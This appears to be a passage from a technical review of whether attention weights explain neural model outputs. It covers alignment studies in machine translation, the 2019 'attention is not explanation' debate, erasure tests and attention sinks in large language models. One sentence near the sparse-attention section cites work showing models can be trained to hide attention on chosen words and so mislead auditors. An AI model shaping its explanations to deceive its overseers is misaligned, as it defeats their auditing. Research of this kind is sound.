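Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, made the first systematic comparison. They ran forced decoding on 508 English-German sentence pairs from the European Parliament, for which RWTH Aachen University had published human alignments. Their attention models had an alignment error rate (AER) of 0.34 to 0.39, compared with 0.32 for the Berkeley Aligner, a conventional program that infers links from patterns across many translated sentence pairs.

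The worst of these models, at 0.39, computed its attention scores from the decoder state alone. The best single model, at 0.34, could attend only to a window of source positions that moved forward one word for every target word. Much of the agreement with annotators may therefore come from the similar word order of English and German, which a network can use without comparing the words themselves.

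Comparing content did help with replacing unknown words. The models wrote a placeholder for any word outside their vocabulary, and Luong and colleagues used the attention weights to find the source word that should replace it. This raised BLEU by 1.8 to 1.9 points for models that compared content and by 1.2 points for the one that did not.

A lower AER did not mean better translation. The model with the moving window had a lower AER than a model that predicted where to place its window (0.34 against 0.36), but also a lower BLEU score (20.4 against 20.9). An ensemble of eight models reached a BLEU of 23.0, but its AER was no better than that of the moving-window model.

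Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, used the same 508 sentence pairs in the other direction, from German to English. They compared two recurrent models, one with input feeding and one without. Input feeding, a design from Luong and colleagues, passes the output of each attention step into the next step, so the decoder has information about where it has already attended. AER was 0.60 without input feeding and 0.37 with it, compared with 0.31 for GIZA++, a conventional aligner. Input feeding also raised BLEU on these sentences from 23.85 to 27.18, but it changes the whole decoder, so the better alignments may not have caused the improvement in translation.

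Ghader and Monz also measured how much weight fell on the words that annotators had linked, instead of looking only at the top word. In the model with input feeding, the average was 54 percent, but it varied greatly between kinds of target word:

| Target word | Share of weight on the aligned source words |
|---|---|
| Numerals | 73% |
| Nouns | 68% |
| Verbs | 49% |
| Adpositions (such as "in" and "of") | 47% |
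| Pronouns | 45% |
| Particles (such as "off" and "up") | 36% |

They also computed an attention loss, which penalises a model for putting little weight on the aligned words. It was almost twice as high for verbs as for nouns, yet the model predicted verbs better than nouns. Nouns may be harder to predict for other reasons, such as being rarer, so the relation within each word class is more informative. For nouns, the model tended to predict a word worse when its weights differed more from the alignment. For verbs, this correlation was low. Of the weight that did not go to the aligned word when the model translated a verb, 16 percent went to adverbs and negations, 14 percent to punctuation, and 9 percent each to auxiliaries, objects and subjects.

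Ghader and Monz concluded that this weight captures information needed to translate verbs. That is plausible for weight on a negation or a subject, although the correlation does not prove it. It is less obvious for weight on punctuation. Their encoder read only from left to right, so its state at a full stop reflected the whole sentence before it, and weight on the full stop may have given the decoder a summary of the sentence.

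### Weights that were off by one

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention with word alignments for six translation directions. They used an automatic aligner, fast-align, as the reference instead of human annotators. They aligned each source sentence with the system's own translation, which avoids forced decoding. On German-English text, fast-align has an alignment error rate of 0.284 against human alignments, so when attention disagrees with fast-align, fast-align may be wrong.

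Koehn and Knowles compared attention weights with fast-align's word alignments in six translation directions, between English and German, Czech or Russian. In every direction except German to English, the source word with the largest weight matched fast-align for 72.5 to 78.0 percent of target words, and the aligned words received 59.7 to 65.0 percent of the weight. From German to English, these figures were 14.9 and 16.0 percent. In the sentence they show, all the links appeared to be off by one position, but the system translated well. They had also seen such a large divergence under other data conditions, and they knew of no intuitive explanation.

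Attention weights that fall on a word's neighbour instead of the word itself need not harm the translation, because the vector at each position also describes the neighbouring words. A decoder can learn to get a word's meaning from the position next to it, as long as it does so consistently.

The timing of attention may explain the shift. At each step, the decoder has just read the previous target word and is about to predict the next one. Luong and colleagues assigned the weights of their content-based models to the word just read, but those of their location-based model to the word about to be predicted. Assigning the weights to the wrong word moves every link by one place. Koehn and Knowles did not test this explanation, and it would not explain why only one of the six directions showed the shift.

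### Transformers put weight on nearly empty tokens

Comparing a transformer's attention with human alignments requires choosing between the target word just read in and the one about to be produced. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, trained German-to-English transformers from five random starting points and tested them with forced decoding and human alignments. In the attention from decoder to encoder, early layers tended to favour the source word matching the target word just read in, while late layers favoured the source word matching the target word about to be produced. In their example, when the decoder had just read "a" and was about to write "student", it attended to "ein" in the early layers and to "Schüler" in the late ones.

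The alignment error rate (AER) in the best layer was 0.477 when the weights were linked to the word about to be produced, and 0.298 when they were linked to the word just read in. Averaged over all layers, it was about 0.68 in both cases, so the weights in most layers do not resemble a word alignment.

Because an input's contribution also depends on the length of its value vector, Kobayashi and colleagues ranked source words by the length of αf(x), where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the input's value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a transformed vector of length 0.1 scores 0.06, less than the 0.2 scored by a word with a weight of 0.2 and a transformed vector of length 1. This ranking reduced the alignment error rate to 0.414 for the word about to be produced and 0.250 for the word just read in. GIZA++ still had a lower error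 rate, at 0.210.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, examined alignment errors in the same kind of model. When they read the weights as alignments for the word about to be produced, 60.6 percent of the errors in the best layer were links to the end-of-sentence token or the final punctuation mark. Training had turned at least one of these two tokens into a null element, with a value vector of almost zero length, and which one depended on the training run.

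The decoder seems to use this null element when the translation so far already determines the next word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà added a little random noise to the vectors of either the source words or the earlier target words, and measured how much the probability of the next word varied. When the model predicted "gentlemen" after "ladies and", it relied largely on the earlier target words, and its attention went to the final tokens. The model writes "Burtone", a speaker's name, in three pieces, and the first piece depended almost entirely on the source. Adpositions, which the context often determines, had more than half of their attention weight on the final tokens in 49.1 percent of cases, compared with 12.4 percent for verbs.

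If that account is right, the smaller weights may still contain information about the aligned word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested this by setting the weights on the final tokens to zero and choosing the largest of the rest. They also weighted each head by its influence on the output, measured with gradients, instead of averaging all heads equally. The table gives each method's AER in its best layer.

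| How the link is chosen | Word about to be produced | Word just read in |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 0.477 | 0.298 |
| Largest norm ‖αf(x)‖ | 0.414 | 0.250 |
| Largest weight, without final tokens | 0.393 | 0.235 |
| Same, with heads weighted by influence | 0.385 | 0.221 |

Ignoring two kinds of token thus improved AER more than using the norms did. But the best layer is the one that agrees most with human annotations, so a user without annotations would need another way to find it. Kobayashi and colleagues tried choosing the layer with the largest average norm. This found the best layer for the word just read in, but for the word about to be produced it chose layers with an AER of 0.830.

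Zenkel and colleagues obtained still better alignments by adding a new attention layer on top of a trained transformer, whose parameters they left unchanged. The layer predicts the next word only from its context vector, so it cannot succeed by putting its weight on a null element. For each sentence pair, they then adjusted the attention weights directly to make the words of the known translation more probable. With further additions, including a preference for linking neighbouring words to neighbouring words, this was the first neural method to beat GIZA++ consistently without learning from a conventional aligner's output. The result means that the transformer's vectors contain enough information to align words well. It is weaker evidence about the transformer's own attention, because the weights come from a layer that takes no part in the translation.

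### Language models that translate

Newer translation systems put even more weight on tokens without content. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) examines NLLB-200, a model for about 200 languages whose input includes a tag naming the language. In all four languages the study analysed, this tag received roughly 40 to 45 percent of the attention. According to the study, earlier measurements of alignment quality that did not filter out such tokens may be badly inflated. The study also found that attention patterns under forced decoding differed substantially from those the model produced while writing its own translation, so forced decoding is a limited guide to the model's attention in normal use.

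General-purpose language models usually have no separate encoder. The instructions, the source text and the translation so far form a single sequence, and attention is divided among all of these tokens. Fuxa and Macháček (2026), in *AlignAtt4LLM*, used one such model, Google's open Gemma-4 E4B, to translate speech while the speaker was still talking. They scored each of its 336 attention heads on how often the source token with the largest weight was the aligned one, and kept the best eight for each target language.

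| Translation from English | Best eight heads | All 336 heads |
|---|---|---|
| German | 90.4% | 68.5% |
| Chinese | 93.5% | 65.8% |
| Italian | 91.9% | 67.4% |

These figures are far higher than those for German-English in 2017, but they come from heads chosen for their agreement with the reference links. Those links also appear to come from another language model, GPT-5-mini, not human annotators. The calculation uses only the weights on source tokens, which are a small part of the total. In a check on 78 short texts, an average of 17 percent of the attention weight from words in the draft translation went to the source and 81 percent to the rest of the prompt, including the instructions and the translation so far.

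Fuxa and Macháček use the alignments in a system that stops writing when the largest weight falls on a source word the speaker has not yet finished. Using all 336 heads instead of the best eight barely changed translation quality (0.885 against 0.879 on an automatic quality score) and added about 0.1 seconds of delay. The large difference in alignment accuracy therefore mattered little for this purpose.

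Systems built for alignment now do well without using attention weights. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (2026) aligns words by comparing source and target word vectors, and reports an average AER of 0.207 on single sentences across six language pairs. *OmniAlign* (2026) reaches 0.085 on Chinese-English text. A language model that translates well can still fail when prompted to align words. GPT-5.4-mini was competitive on single sentences in some language pairs, but its AER was close to 1 on whole documents.

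### Why a mismatch need not be an error

Annotators link words that mean the same thing, but a decoder choosing the next word needs more than the meaning of its counterpart in the source. Koehn and Knowles give the example of a verb, whose correct translation may depend on its subject and object. The translation of the German "er läuft", for instance, may depend on whether "er" refers to a person, who runs, or an engine, which is running. Attention to the subject when translating the verb would count as an alignment error, although it could improve the translation.

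Each source vector also carries context from the rest of the sentence, so a weight on one position can bring in the meaning of another. The good translations from German with misplaced weights suggest that this happens. When the words already written determine the next one, as in "ladies and gentlemen", attention may be most useful if it adds nothing from the source.

These explanations could account for almost any mismatch, so each case needs its own evidence. Ferrando and Costa-jussà have some for the final tokens, whose value vectors were close to zero, and their noise test showed a dependence on earlier target words. Ghader and Monz have weaker evidence for verbs. Other mismatches may be mistakes. In the transformer, almost 40 percent of the errors for the word about to be produced did not involve the final tokens, and these included links to the wrong ordinary word. Annotation noise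 cannot explain most of the gap, because GIZA++ reached an AER of 0.210 on German-English, less than half the transformer's 0.477.

### Agreement and causal relevance

Agreement with annotators cannot establish that an input influenced a translation. GIZA++ matches the human links better than the transformer's attention weights do, but it is not used to produce the transformer's translation.

Alignments that agree better with human annotations can explain less about the model's output. Ferrando and Costa-jussà argue this about alignments for the word the decoder has just read in, which have the lower AER. They show that the decoder can match this word with its source counterpart, while its output is the next word. They therefore based their analysis of the model's behaviour on the alignments that agreed less well with annotators. From German to English, by contrast, the translations were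 good although the weights pointed to the wrong words.

None of these comparisons measured agreement before and after a distribution shift. Koehn and Knowles tested their systems on unfamiliar domains and very long sentences, but in those tests they measured only translation quality. A model whose weights match the annotators' alignments on parliamentary debates may not match them on film subtitles, or may match them and still translate badly because the words are unfamiliar.

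Agreement with human alignments is more useful for deciding where to intervene in a model. In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) found that every language model they studied has a small set of attention heads that map source tokens to target tokens, and that these heads are largely the same across language pairs. Removing them sharply reduced translation quality, while removing other heads at random had little effect.

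## Changing or erasing attention weights in small models

Researchers can test directly whether an attention weight influenced an output by changing the weight and running the network again. In 2019, several groups did this with small networks that classify texts or answer questions, and they disagreed about whether the weights explain the outputs. Much of the disagreement came from differences between networks and tasks, and some from different ideas of what counts as an explanation.

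### Comparing weights with other measures of importance

Researchers often shade the words with large attention weights and present them as the reason for a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain the output, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different output.

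Jain and Wallace's main network used a bidirectional LSTM encoder, which produces one hidden state per word. Attention takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and a final layer turns the average into a probability for each answer. They trained the network on seven text classification tasks, on question answering and on natural language inference. For comparison, they trained a network with an averaging encoder, which transforms each word's vector separately, so a word's representation contains no information about its neighbours.

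A word's leave-one-out importance is the total variation distance between the network's output probabilities with and without that word. This distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. If deleting a word changes the probabilities from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), its importance is (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3.

Gradient importance measures how fast the output changes when the input for a word changes slightly. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights constant in this calculation, so it includes a word's effect on the output through the hidden states but not through the weights.

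They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which checks whether two rankings put each pair of words in the same order. If C pairs agree and D pairs disagree, τ = (C − D) / (C + D). Four words form six pairs, so a single disagreement gives (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The table shows the mean correlation between attention weights and gradient importance for some of the tasks, with a range where the values differ between classes.

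| Task | Recurrent encoder | Averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital discharge summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles (CNN) | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Questions needing two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Natural language inference (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 |

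Across all tasks, the means ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with the recurrent encoder and from 0.48 to 0.84 with the averaging encoder. Leave-one-out importance gave a similar range for the recurrent encoder, from 0.05 to 0.44.

Noise could explain part of attention's weak correlation with gradients and leave-one-out importance, because long texts contain many irrelevant words whose order in any ranking is arbitrary. But the same noise should have weakened the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out importance, and those two agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, except in natural language inference. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that neither measure is a ground truth for importance, and that attention might still agree with them on the few most important words.

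### Different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights would change the output by shuffling the learned weights among the words 100 times, keeping the hidden states fixed, and recording the median change. For many texts the output barely changed, even when one word had a large weight.

They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the learned weights but leave the output almost the same. For classification, they allowed the output to change by at most 0.01. They measured the difference between the weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found adversarial weights whose divergence from the learned weights was close to that maximum.

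One example is a review by someone who considered walking out of the film and called it a "waste of time". The learned weights were highest on "waste", and the network gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. The adversarial weights were highest on "was", and the probability was still 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the output, so highlighting either word would mislead a reader.

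The main exception was the Diabetes task, where the network predicts whether a discharge summary has the code for diabetes. When the network had detected diabetes, changing the attention weights greatly affected the output. Jain and Wallace suspected the reason was that a few words identify these patients almost with certainty.

### Why the encoder matters

A hidden state in a recurrent network can contain information from the whole text. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, showed what this does to the output. The final layer multiplies the context vector by a matrix W and adds a constant b. Because the attention weights αᵢ sum to one, the score before conversion to a probability is

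W(Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ) + b = Σᵢ αᵢ(Whᵢ + b)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the scores that the individual hidden states would produce alone. Suppose every hidden state in a review would give a score of −4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.01. Any set of weights then gives a probability of 0.01, whether most of the weight is on "waste" or "was". If instead the state at "waste" scored −9.2 and all others scored 0, a weight of 0.5 on "waste" would also give 0.01, but moving that weight to other words would raise the probability to 0.5.

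Tutek and Šnajder found that the output of ordinary LSTM classifiers often depended little on the attention weights. On AG News, where the task is to tell business news from world news, a single hidden state gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.89. They then trained networks with a penalty for moving a word's hidden state far from that word's input vector. The average fell to 0.62, so the output depended more on the weights.

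On IMDB film reviews, shuffling the attention weights lowered the ordinary network's F1 by 13.4 points and the penalised network's by 43.3. F1 combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. With the weights intact, the two networks scored similarly, at 88.3 and 87.1. Adding layers to the ordinary network reduced the effect of shuffling, and with three LSTM layers the score fell by only 1.4 points. A stronger recurrent encoder can therefore make attention weights less informative about the output.

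### Weights as part of a trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiments with alternative weights. They argued that attention weights are not free parameters, because a trained component computes them from the hidden states. Jain and Wallace had bypassed that component and chosen new weights separately for each text. For an average IMDB review of 179 words, the search could adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single number, so its success is unsurprising.

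Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that several sets of weights may each give a sensible explanation of the same output. This answers the argument about "waste" and "was" only if the aim is a plausible explanation. They agreed that, for a faithful explanation, it matters whether a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In the simplest, they trained the same LSTM network with uniform attention weights instead of learned ones. With uniform weights, the network scored an F1 of 0.960 on AG News, compared with 0.964 with learned weights, and 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups, compared with 0.942. They dropped both tasks because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The gap was larger on Diabetes, at 0.706 compared with 0.775.

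Another test measures how much the weights vary between training runs with different random starting points. On film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the weights hardly changed. On the Diabetes dataset, they varied widely for patients without the diagnosis, perhaps because no single word in their records shows that the disease is absent. A large difference between learned and adversarial weights is less surprising when retraining alone also produces large differences.

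In a third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter used the weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word without its context. They kept the weights fixed while training this network and compared weights from several sources. The table gives the F1 scores, with those of the LSTM networks for reference.

| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
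| LSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-level, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-level, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-level, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-level, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The word-level network performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. The difference is largest on Diabetes, where an average record has 1,858 words. With uniform weights, a single informative word in such a record gets about 0.05 percent of the weight, and the network has no recurrent encoder to copy that word's content to other positions.

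The adversarial weights came from the fourth test, which answers the objection about free parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to match the first one's outputs while moving its weights away from the first one's. The training loss for each text was

TVD(y₂, y₁) − λ KL(α₂ ‖ α₁)

where TVD is the total variation distance between the two outputs, KL measures how far the new weights differ from the old ones, and λ sets how much that difference counts. On all four tasks, they found networks with nearly unchanged F1 scores and an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of at least 0.4. Such networks therefore exist, although their weights usually could not move as far as in Jain and Wallace's search without changing the outputs more.

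The guiding test gives the clearest evidence on SST and IMDB, where the adversarial network still scored 0.815 and 0.905, but its weights guided the word-level network to scores well below those for uniform weights. On Diabetes, the adversarial network's own score had already dropped to 0.690, so the word-level network's low score of 0.503 with its weights is less clear evidence.

On Anemia, where the task is to tell chronic from acute anemia, the adversarial weights worked as well as the LSTM's. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggested that this was because a large share of the examples are positive, and each of those contains a handful of indicative words that an adversary can hardly avoid. They also noted that the adversarial weights stayed closer to the original ones on this task, with a divergence of 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 on the others. That difference seems too small to explain the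 result by itself.

The guiding test shows that the LSTM's weights tend to favour words that help to find the correct answer, but not that the LSTM's own output depended on those words. It therefore measures task relevance rather than faithfulness. The weights also come from a network that has processed the whole text, so they may pass on some of its conclusions. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves warned against treating attention weights as the one true account of how a model links inputs to outputs.

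### Erasing the inputs with the largest weights

A heavily weighted hidden state may matter to the output even if it doesn't represent a single word. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) therefore tested only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states by importance. They set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to one. Rescaling keeps the context vector from shrinking to a size that never occurred in training, but a network may still respond oddly to an input with parts missing.

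A little algebra shows when such an erasure can matter. Let ε be the total weight of the erased states, v their weighted average, c the original context vector and c′ the new one. Then c = εv + (1 − ε)c′, and so

c − c′ = ε(v − c′)

Erasing attention weights changes the context vector much only if the erased states had a large total weight and differed from the remaining states. In a recurrent network whose hidden states all support the same answer, erasing the state with the largest weight has little effect, however large that weight is.

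Serrano and Smith trained classifiers to predict topics or review ratings, with five or ten classes. In one design, attention combines words into sentence vectors and then combines the sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. They erased either the sentence with the largest weight or a random one. In 84 to 90 percent of test texts, neither erasure changed the predicted class. In 8 to 12 percent, erasing the top sentence changed the class but erasing the random one did not, and the reverse was far less common. So the weights are informative, but the network rarely depended on the top sentence, perhaps because several sentences supported the same class.

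They then ranked the states and erased them from the top down until the prediction changed. A better ranking changes the prediction with fewer erasures. Ranking by attention weight usually did better than a random order but worse than ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. For every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than the attention ranking on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. Some recurrent models kept their prediction until almost every state was erased.

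The encoder again made a large difference. Predictions changed much sooner with a convolutional encoder, which mixes each word only with its two neighbours on either side, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked the inputs about as well as gradients or better, though their product often did better still. Removing the encoder also lowered accuracy, from 56.6 to 50.2 percent on Amazon reviews for a network with one attention layer over all words.

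A later study, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, seems to contradict these results. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) estimated how much information about the output the hidden states contain at each rank of attention weight. With an LSTM encoder and Bahdanau and colleagues' additive scorer, the order by attention weight agreed closely with the order by information. The average tau, weighted towards the top ranks, was 0.92. Agreement was lower with other encoders and scorers, and the average for dot-product attention was only 0.45.

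Wen and colleagues calculated one information value per rank for the whole test set. Their result means that the states with the largest weight are the most informative on average, but many individual rankings could still be poor. Serrano and Smith instead asked which states decided the prediction for each text. Wen and colleagues also found that the order became unreliable when weights were close together, and they did not trace the hidden states back to the words.

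Their result for adversarial networks helps to explain the earlier debate. When they trained networks to have different weights from the original but similar outputs, the agreement between weight and information fell by at most 0.09. The adversarial network probably puts the useful information in different hidden states and gives those states the large weights. If so, its weights can correctly show which of its own hidden states are informative, even though they highlight different words from the original network's weights.

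### Tasks in which attention is indispensable

Most of the 2019 experiments used classifiers that process a single text. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, compared these with networks that process a pair of texts and networks that translate. They made the attention weights uniform, either throughout training or only afterwards. The table shows accuracy in percent, or BLEU for translation.

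| Task | Learned weights | Uniform from the start | Uniform after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 |
| Natural language inference (SNLI) | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 |
| Questions about news articles (CNN) | 63.4 | 32.6 | 7.5 |
| English-German translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 |

Vashishth and colleagues attributed the difference to what the weights depend on. In a single-text classifier, each score depends only on a word's own hidden state and on parameters shared by all texts. Attention then acts as a gate, a multiplier that lets more or less of a vector through. In the other tasks, the score also depends on a second text or on the decoder's state, so the same word can get a large weight for one question and a small one for another.

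The inference network's design explains much of its drop in accuracy. Its final layer receives only the weighted average of the premise's hidden states, and the hypothesis enters the calculation only through the weights. Making the weights uniform therefore removes all information about the hypothesis, and accuracy falls to about the 33 percent expected from guessing among three answers.

A model can depend on the exact pattern of its attention weights even when the size of each weight is a poor measure of how much the word at that position contributed. Highlighting the heavily weighted words therefore does not reliably explain the output. Uniform weights ruin performance on both question answering and natural language inference. Yet with the recurrent encoder, Jain and Wallace's correlations between attention weights and other measures of word importance were no better for question answering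 than for film reviews, and reached only 0.44 for natural language inference.

Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to the prediction. With learned weights, people said yes for 84 percent of film reviews and 98.5 percent of short stories with questions. After the weights were randomly shuffled, most of the highlighted words made no sense. Accuracy fell only from 91 to 84 percent on the film reviews, but from 98 to 24 percent on the stories. People therefore found the learned film-review weights plausible even though the network could largely do without them.

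When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in successive layers of two transformers, BERT and a translation model, however, performance dropped substantially on all three kinds of task, including single-text classification. Self-attention computes a separate set of weights for every position, and these weights control how information moves between words. Shuffling them therefore changes the representations themselves, whereas shuffling the weights above an LSTM leaves its hidden states intact.

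### Weights that look like explanations

If large weights on a few words make a clearer explanation, forcing the other weights to zero might help. Sparsemax, an alternative to softmax, does this by choosing the non-negative weights summing to one that are closest to the scores. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, while sparsemax gives 1, 0 and 0.

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) measured how widely each hidden state's dependence was spread over the input words in LSTMs and transformers on three text classification tasks. Their scale runs from 0 for one word to 1 for all words equally. For the LSTM on IMDB reviews, the value was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. Even if only one hidden state has a non-zero attention weight, that state can therefore still depend on a large part of the review.

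On the same reviews, making the weights sparser reduced their correlation with word importance. Meister and colleagues suggested that a network with fewer states to attend to may spread information differently among its hidden states. They concluded that we shouldn't assume sparse attention is easier to interpret. They also noted that Treviso and Martins (2020) found that sparsity improved a different kind of explanation.

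*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) shows that models can also be deliberately trained to put little attention weight on a chosen set of words, which misleads auditors who rely on the weights.

### A masking test in a forecasting model

Erasure tests have since spread beyond language. Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, used one to check a network that forecasts irregularly timed measurements, such as the blood tests of patients in intensive care. For each variable, the network receives the latest value, the time since that measurement and the recent trend, and attention then weighs the variables against one another. Each variable's key and value are computed from that variable alone, so a weight on sodium refers only to sodium. This design resembles the averaging encoder, for which Jain and Wallace's correlations were highest.

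The test used records from a collection of 8,000 intensive-care stays with 37 variables. For each forecast, Joshi and Hauskrecht set the three largest attention weights to zero, rescaled the others and measured the mean squared error. The error rose by 0.0417, from about 0.0023. Masking the three variables with the smallest weights changed it by only about −0.00001. They concluded that the weights faithfully reflect which variables influence the forecasts.

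The large increase shows that the heavily weighted variables mattered as a group. The result for the smallest weights adds little, because under the erasure formula, erasing weights close to zero almost always produces a near-zero change. Joshi and Hauskrecht did not report a comparison with three random variables or with a gradient ranking, which had usually outperformed attention in Serrano and Smith's text classifiers.

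The effect also varied widely. For sodium, masking the top three raised the error from 0.0010 to 0.0479, but for the liver enzyme ALT only from 0.0025 to 0.0036. The most important input may often be the variable's own last value. In one forecast of creatinine, a marker of kidney function, creatinine itself received 0.84 of the weight in a list of the most attended variables. The network also adds its attention-based correction to the last observed value, so the weights can explain only the correction.

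### Which conclusions hold for which networks

For recurrent networks that classify a single text, Jain and Wallace's sceptical conclusion largely holds. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the learned weights are not arbitrary, but their adversarial networks reached almost the same F1 scores with very different weights. Tasks in which a few words settle the answer, such as Diabetes, are an exception. Even for Diabetes, the evidence covers only patients who have the diagnosis, because the weights for the others varied between training runs.

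The broader claim in Jain and Wallace's title is too strong. When each value vector comes from one input, the weights are a useful but imperfect guide to influence. When the weights carry information from a second text, the output depends on them, but if a recurrent encoder has already mixed the words, the size of a weight still doesn't reveal how important an individual word is. For transformers, the shuffling experiments show that attention weights matter collectively, but not that a large weight in a given layer identifies an influential word.

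All of these experiments tested networks on data from the same source as their training data, so none measured whether the weights still track influence after a distribution shift. The uniform-weight test would be easy to repeat on shifted data. If a network did as well on that data with uniform weights as with learned ones, selection could not be the reason for its robustness. Even without a shift, learned weights raised the LSTM's F1 score on IMDB reviews by only 0.023 over uniform weights.

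## Tracing which attention heads drive the output of large language models

Most of the networks in the 2019 experiments computed one set of attention weights per text. A large language model computes hundreds for every word it writes. For example, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 1,024 heads, each with its own weights over all earlier tokens. Averaging the heads gives a single map that looks like the older heat maps, but it counts every head equally, regardless of how much each contributes to the output. The map is also less precise because the upper layers attend to representations that already mix information from several words. In addition, much of the weight, almost half in some models, goes to a single token with little content.

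### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that many positions give a large attention weight, whatever the text is about. It is usually the first token, often a start marker. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, trained a language model with 15 billion parameters in which the first token received 46.7 percent of the attention weight on average, and 83 percent in one layer.

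Because softmax weights must sum to one, even an idle head has to put its weight somewhere. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that early tokens are a natural place because every later position can attend to them. Ran-Milo proved that one-layer softmax models need a sink for certain tasks. He also proved a weaker result for models with any number of layers, which is that at least one layer must put nearly all its weight on the start marker at some position where the model should output nothing. The one-layer proof assumes only that the weights sum to at least some fixed positive amount and that adding an input never raises the weight of another. One-layer models would therefore still need a sink if softmax were replaced with another function that has both properties.

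Ran-Milo describes two heads in real models that behave this way. One, in Google's Gemma 7B, responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker. The other, in Meta's Llama 2-7B, attends to many different tokens in computer code but concentrates on the first token in Wikipedia text. A change of domain can therefore make a head inactive.

A model's output can also depend on a sink that is irrelevant to the task. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes sinks as concentrated in specialised heads, many of them expendable. Yet removing the start marker can badly damage a model trained with it. This may be because softmax makes a head's weights sum to one. If a sink holds 0.9 of the weight, removing it multiplies every other weight by ten, so a previously idle head starts adding a blend of arbitrary words. Masking the largest sinks does little harm to diffusion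 language models, which refine a whole text in repeated passes instead of writing it from left to right.

### Gates that turn heads off

A head would not need a sink if it had another way to output nothing. Qiu and colleagues gave it one by multiplying its output by a gate. For the token at position i, with vector xᵢ, the output becomes

oᵢ = σ(Wxᵢ) ⊙ Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ

where W is a learned matrix, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies number by number. A gate near 0 silences the head at that position, whatever its weights are. The table compares versions of the gate in the same model. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better.

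| Gate | First token's share of the weight | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One for every number in each head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors instead of the output | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Limited to values from 0.5 to 1 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

A gate that could not fall below 0.5, and so could not turn a head off, left the sink almost intact. This supports the idea that sinks serve as off switches. The gate still lowered perplexity a little, so part of the benefit of gating is unrelated to sinks. Qiu and colleagues also found that gated models lost less accuracy when extended to longer texts.

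Adding gates to an already trained model may work less well. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) added them to two Qwen3 models by fine-tuning, and the models scored lower than with the paper's own method for reducing the effect of sinks. An earlier proposal, which *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* credits to Miller (2023), adds a constant to the denominator of softmax. Like a null element with a fixed score, the constant lets all the weights shrink towards zero together.

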